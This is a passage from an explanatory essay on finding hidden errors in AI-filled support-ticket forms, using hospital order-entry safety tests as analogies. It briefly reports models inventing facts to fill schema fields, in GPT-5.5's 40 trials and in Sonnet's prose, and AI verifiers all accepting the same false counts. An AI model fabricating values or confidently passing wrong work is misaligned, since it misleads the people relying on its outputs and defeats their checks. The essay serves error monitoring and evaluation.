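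However, retract-and-reorder finds only the errors that a doctor notices. Of the events it flagged, 76.2% were errors, but that figure doesn't measure how many errors it missed. Spector and colleagues reply that near misses have the same causes as harmful errors and are up to 100 times as common. That is plausible when a doctor is interrupted while ordering, but less convincing when a wrong dose looks right to the doctor, who then has no reason to cancel it.

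For support tickets, the equivalent event is a staff member changing one of the model's values soon after opening the ticket, when the customer hasn't sent a new message. The company should ask those staff about a sample of these changes on the same day. Having them pick a reason from a menu would take less time but be less reliable. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) cites a study of orders that clinicians had cancelled as mistakes. About 93% of the cancelled orders were real errors, but the reason the clinician had selected was accurate only about 70% of the time.

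A fall in corrections can mean either that the model has improved or that the staff have stopped checking. If a program issues refunds directly from the form, there will be no corrections to count.

### Entering known mistakes

A hospital can look for errors before they happen by entering orders it knows are wrong and seeing what the software does. Researchers did this with 13 ordering systems at 16 sites, using mistakes from real error reports. Experienced users entered 375 faulty orders for test patients, and the systems accepted 298 of them. One of the mistakes was ordering 60 millilitres of insulin instead of 60 units, which at the usual strength is about 100 times too much. The systems accepted that order in three quarters of the attempts.

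The users knew the orders were wrong and had instructions to get them through, and nobody tested whether a pharmacist would have stepped in. So the result shows what the software allows, but not how often such orders reach patients.

One of the systems gave no warnings. Staff had turned off every alert for an upgrade several months earlier, and nobody realised the alerts were still off until the researchers arrived.

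The Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that rates hospitals, runs a regular test of this kind. Hospitals receive a set of invented patients and orders, enter them in their own systems, and record which warnings appear. According to Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), a hospital passes if its software warns of at least 60% of common, serious prescribing errors, so it can pass while missing 40% of them.

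The results depend heavily on how each hospital sets up its software. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, tested a commercial database of drug warnings with every warning switched on, and it scored 94%. Hospitals using the same database in 2018 averaged 65.7%, ranging from 24.2% to 100%. The brand of records software each hospital used explained almost none of the variation.

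A score of 94% may not be ideal, because many doctors would learn to ignore the warnings if a system showed every possible one. But a hospital that relied on the vendor's score would badly misjudge its own protection. An AI developer would make the same mistake by relying on a provider's published accuracy or pre-launch tests after somebody has edited the prompt or the list of options.

The software company could test its live system in two ways. It could send invented messages that are likely to cause errors, such as one with no order number or one that mentions a deadline only in the last line. It could also slip finished forms with wrong values into the reviewers' queue. If reviewers catch only 12 of 20 such forms, they are probably missing many real errors too. Each test item needs a hidden label so that the company's software doesn't pay an invented refund.

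Developers should rerun the tests after every change to the model, prompt, schema or defaults, and should vary the items. Leapfrog gives each hospital a slightly different test to prevent cheating. A developer who keeps adjusting a prompt until it passes the same 20 messages will learn little about how it handles new ones.

### Warning signals from the model

Software can also check every output for signs of trouble, such as high discarded probability. If discarded probability is high for the urgency field, the model gave a lot of probability to text the form doesn't allow, so somebody should read the ticket.

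A low value is much less informative. The review that reads "Arrived Tuesday" shows why. The middle column below repeats the earlier example, and the right-hand column shows invented figures for a model with more training in following schemas:

| Answer | Original model | Model trained to obey schemas |
|---|---|---|
| cannot tell (blocked) | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| positive | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| negative | 0.03 | 0.30 |
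| mixed | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Discarded probability | 90% | 1% |

Neither model has evidence of what the customer thought. But training that rewards outputs for fitting the schema can teach a model to put its probability on the allowed values even without evidence for them. The model then gives almost no probability to the honest answer, so the constraint blocks almost nothing and the blocked probability no longer serves as a warning.

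GPT-5.5 probably behaves this way. In Usman's test, it invented public reactions in all 40 trials with a form that had no escape values, even though nothing enforced the format. If it had put most of its probability on a refusal or on "insufficient evidence", some of the 40 answers should have broken the schema. Enforcing the schema would therefore have discarded little probability in that field. Measuring discarded probability is likely to be most useful with models that follow schemas less readily, and it requires access to the model's probabilities before blocking, which a commercial service may not provide.

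How often the model uses escape values is easier to track. Suppose staff know from old tickets that about 30% of customers leave out their order number. There is no obvious problem if the model returns null for 28% of tickets, but if it returns null for only 4%, it is almost certainly inventing order numbers or copying some other number into the field. The company should track each field separately, because a model may use null correctly for order numbers and never use "cannot tell" for urgency.

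A model may also choose the first option or the default too often. The company can test for the effect of position by shuffling the categories for a random 5% of live tickets. Counting how often the model chooses each category isn't enough, because "billing" may be both first on the list and the most common problem. If the model chooses "billing" for 48% of tickets when it comes first and 39% when it comes last, and there are enough tickets to rule out chance, position is affecting its answers. When ordinary code fills in the defaults, the company only needs to label and count them.

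The most direct way to find hidden errors is to rerun a sample of messages without the format and look for disagreements. The company asks the model for a short prose answer to each message and compares it with the completed form. This would have exposed nearly all of GPT-5.5's invented reactions, because it rarely invented any in prose. It would have exposed few of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, because Sonnet invented them in prose too. Agreement between the two versions therefore doesn't show that the form is correct, since both can contain the same error.

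Some disagreement is random variation, which the company can measure by rerunning the form as well. The two reruns about triple the cost of processing each sampled ticket, and the company must prevent them from triggering any real action.

Staff corrections can show which of these signals deserve attention. If staff change the urgency on 12% of tickets with high discarded probability and on 3% of the others, the signal helps reviewers find real errors. If the two rates are the same, reviewers' time is better spent elsewhere.

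### Estimating how many errors remain

If the company reviews only suspicious tickets, it can't tell how many errors there are, because it will never see a wrong ticket that triggers no signal. It also needs to review a random sample of tickets and compare each form with the customer's message.

Suppose it reviews 300 random tickets and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be about 1%. If p is the true rate, the chance that one ticket is correct is 1 − p, and the chance that all 300 are correct is (1 − p)^300. The highest rate that would produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time is the solution to:

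```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p ≈ 0.01
```

If a review finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of tickets reviewed gives a rough upper limit on the error rate. For a company that handles 200,000 tickets a year, a rate of 1% means 2,000 wrong ones. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 reviews without an error.

This assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. In the browser-agent study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers. If the company's reviewer catches only half of the errors, the true error rate could still be about 2% when the reviewer finds none in a sample of 300.

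A second reviewer can help to estimate how many errors the reviewers are missing. Suppose two people check the same large batch of tickets without seeing each other's notes. Alice finds 40 errors and Ben finds 30, and 20 of the errors are on both lists. Ben found 20 of Alice's 40, which suggests that he catches about half of all errors. If his 30 are half of the total, the total is 60:

```
40 × 30 / 20 = 60
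```

Between them they found 50 different errors (40 + 30 − 20) out of an estimated 60, so about 10 probably remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. Chance alone gives the estimated total a 95% range of roughly 50 to 70.

The larger risk is that Alice and Ben miss the same kind of error. Suppose the batch also contains 40 wrong refund decisions that can only be found by checking the billing records, which neither of them opens. The true total is then 100, but their lists don't change, so the formula still gives 60.

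Two AI reviewers could be even more misleading. In Jeffries's experiment, all three AI verifiers accepted the same false document counts because they had read the same faulty search results. Reviewers who miss the same errors will have lists that overlap heavily, and the more the lists overlap, the lower the formula's estimate of the errors that remain. It would be better for Ben to check the billing records, or phone some of the customers, while Alice reads the messages.
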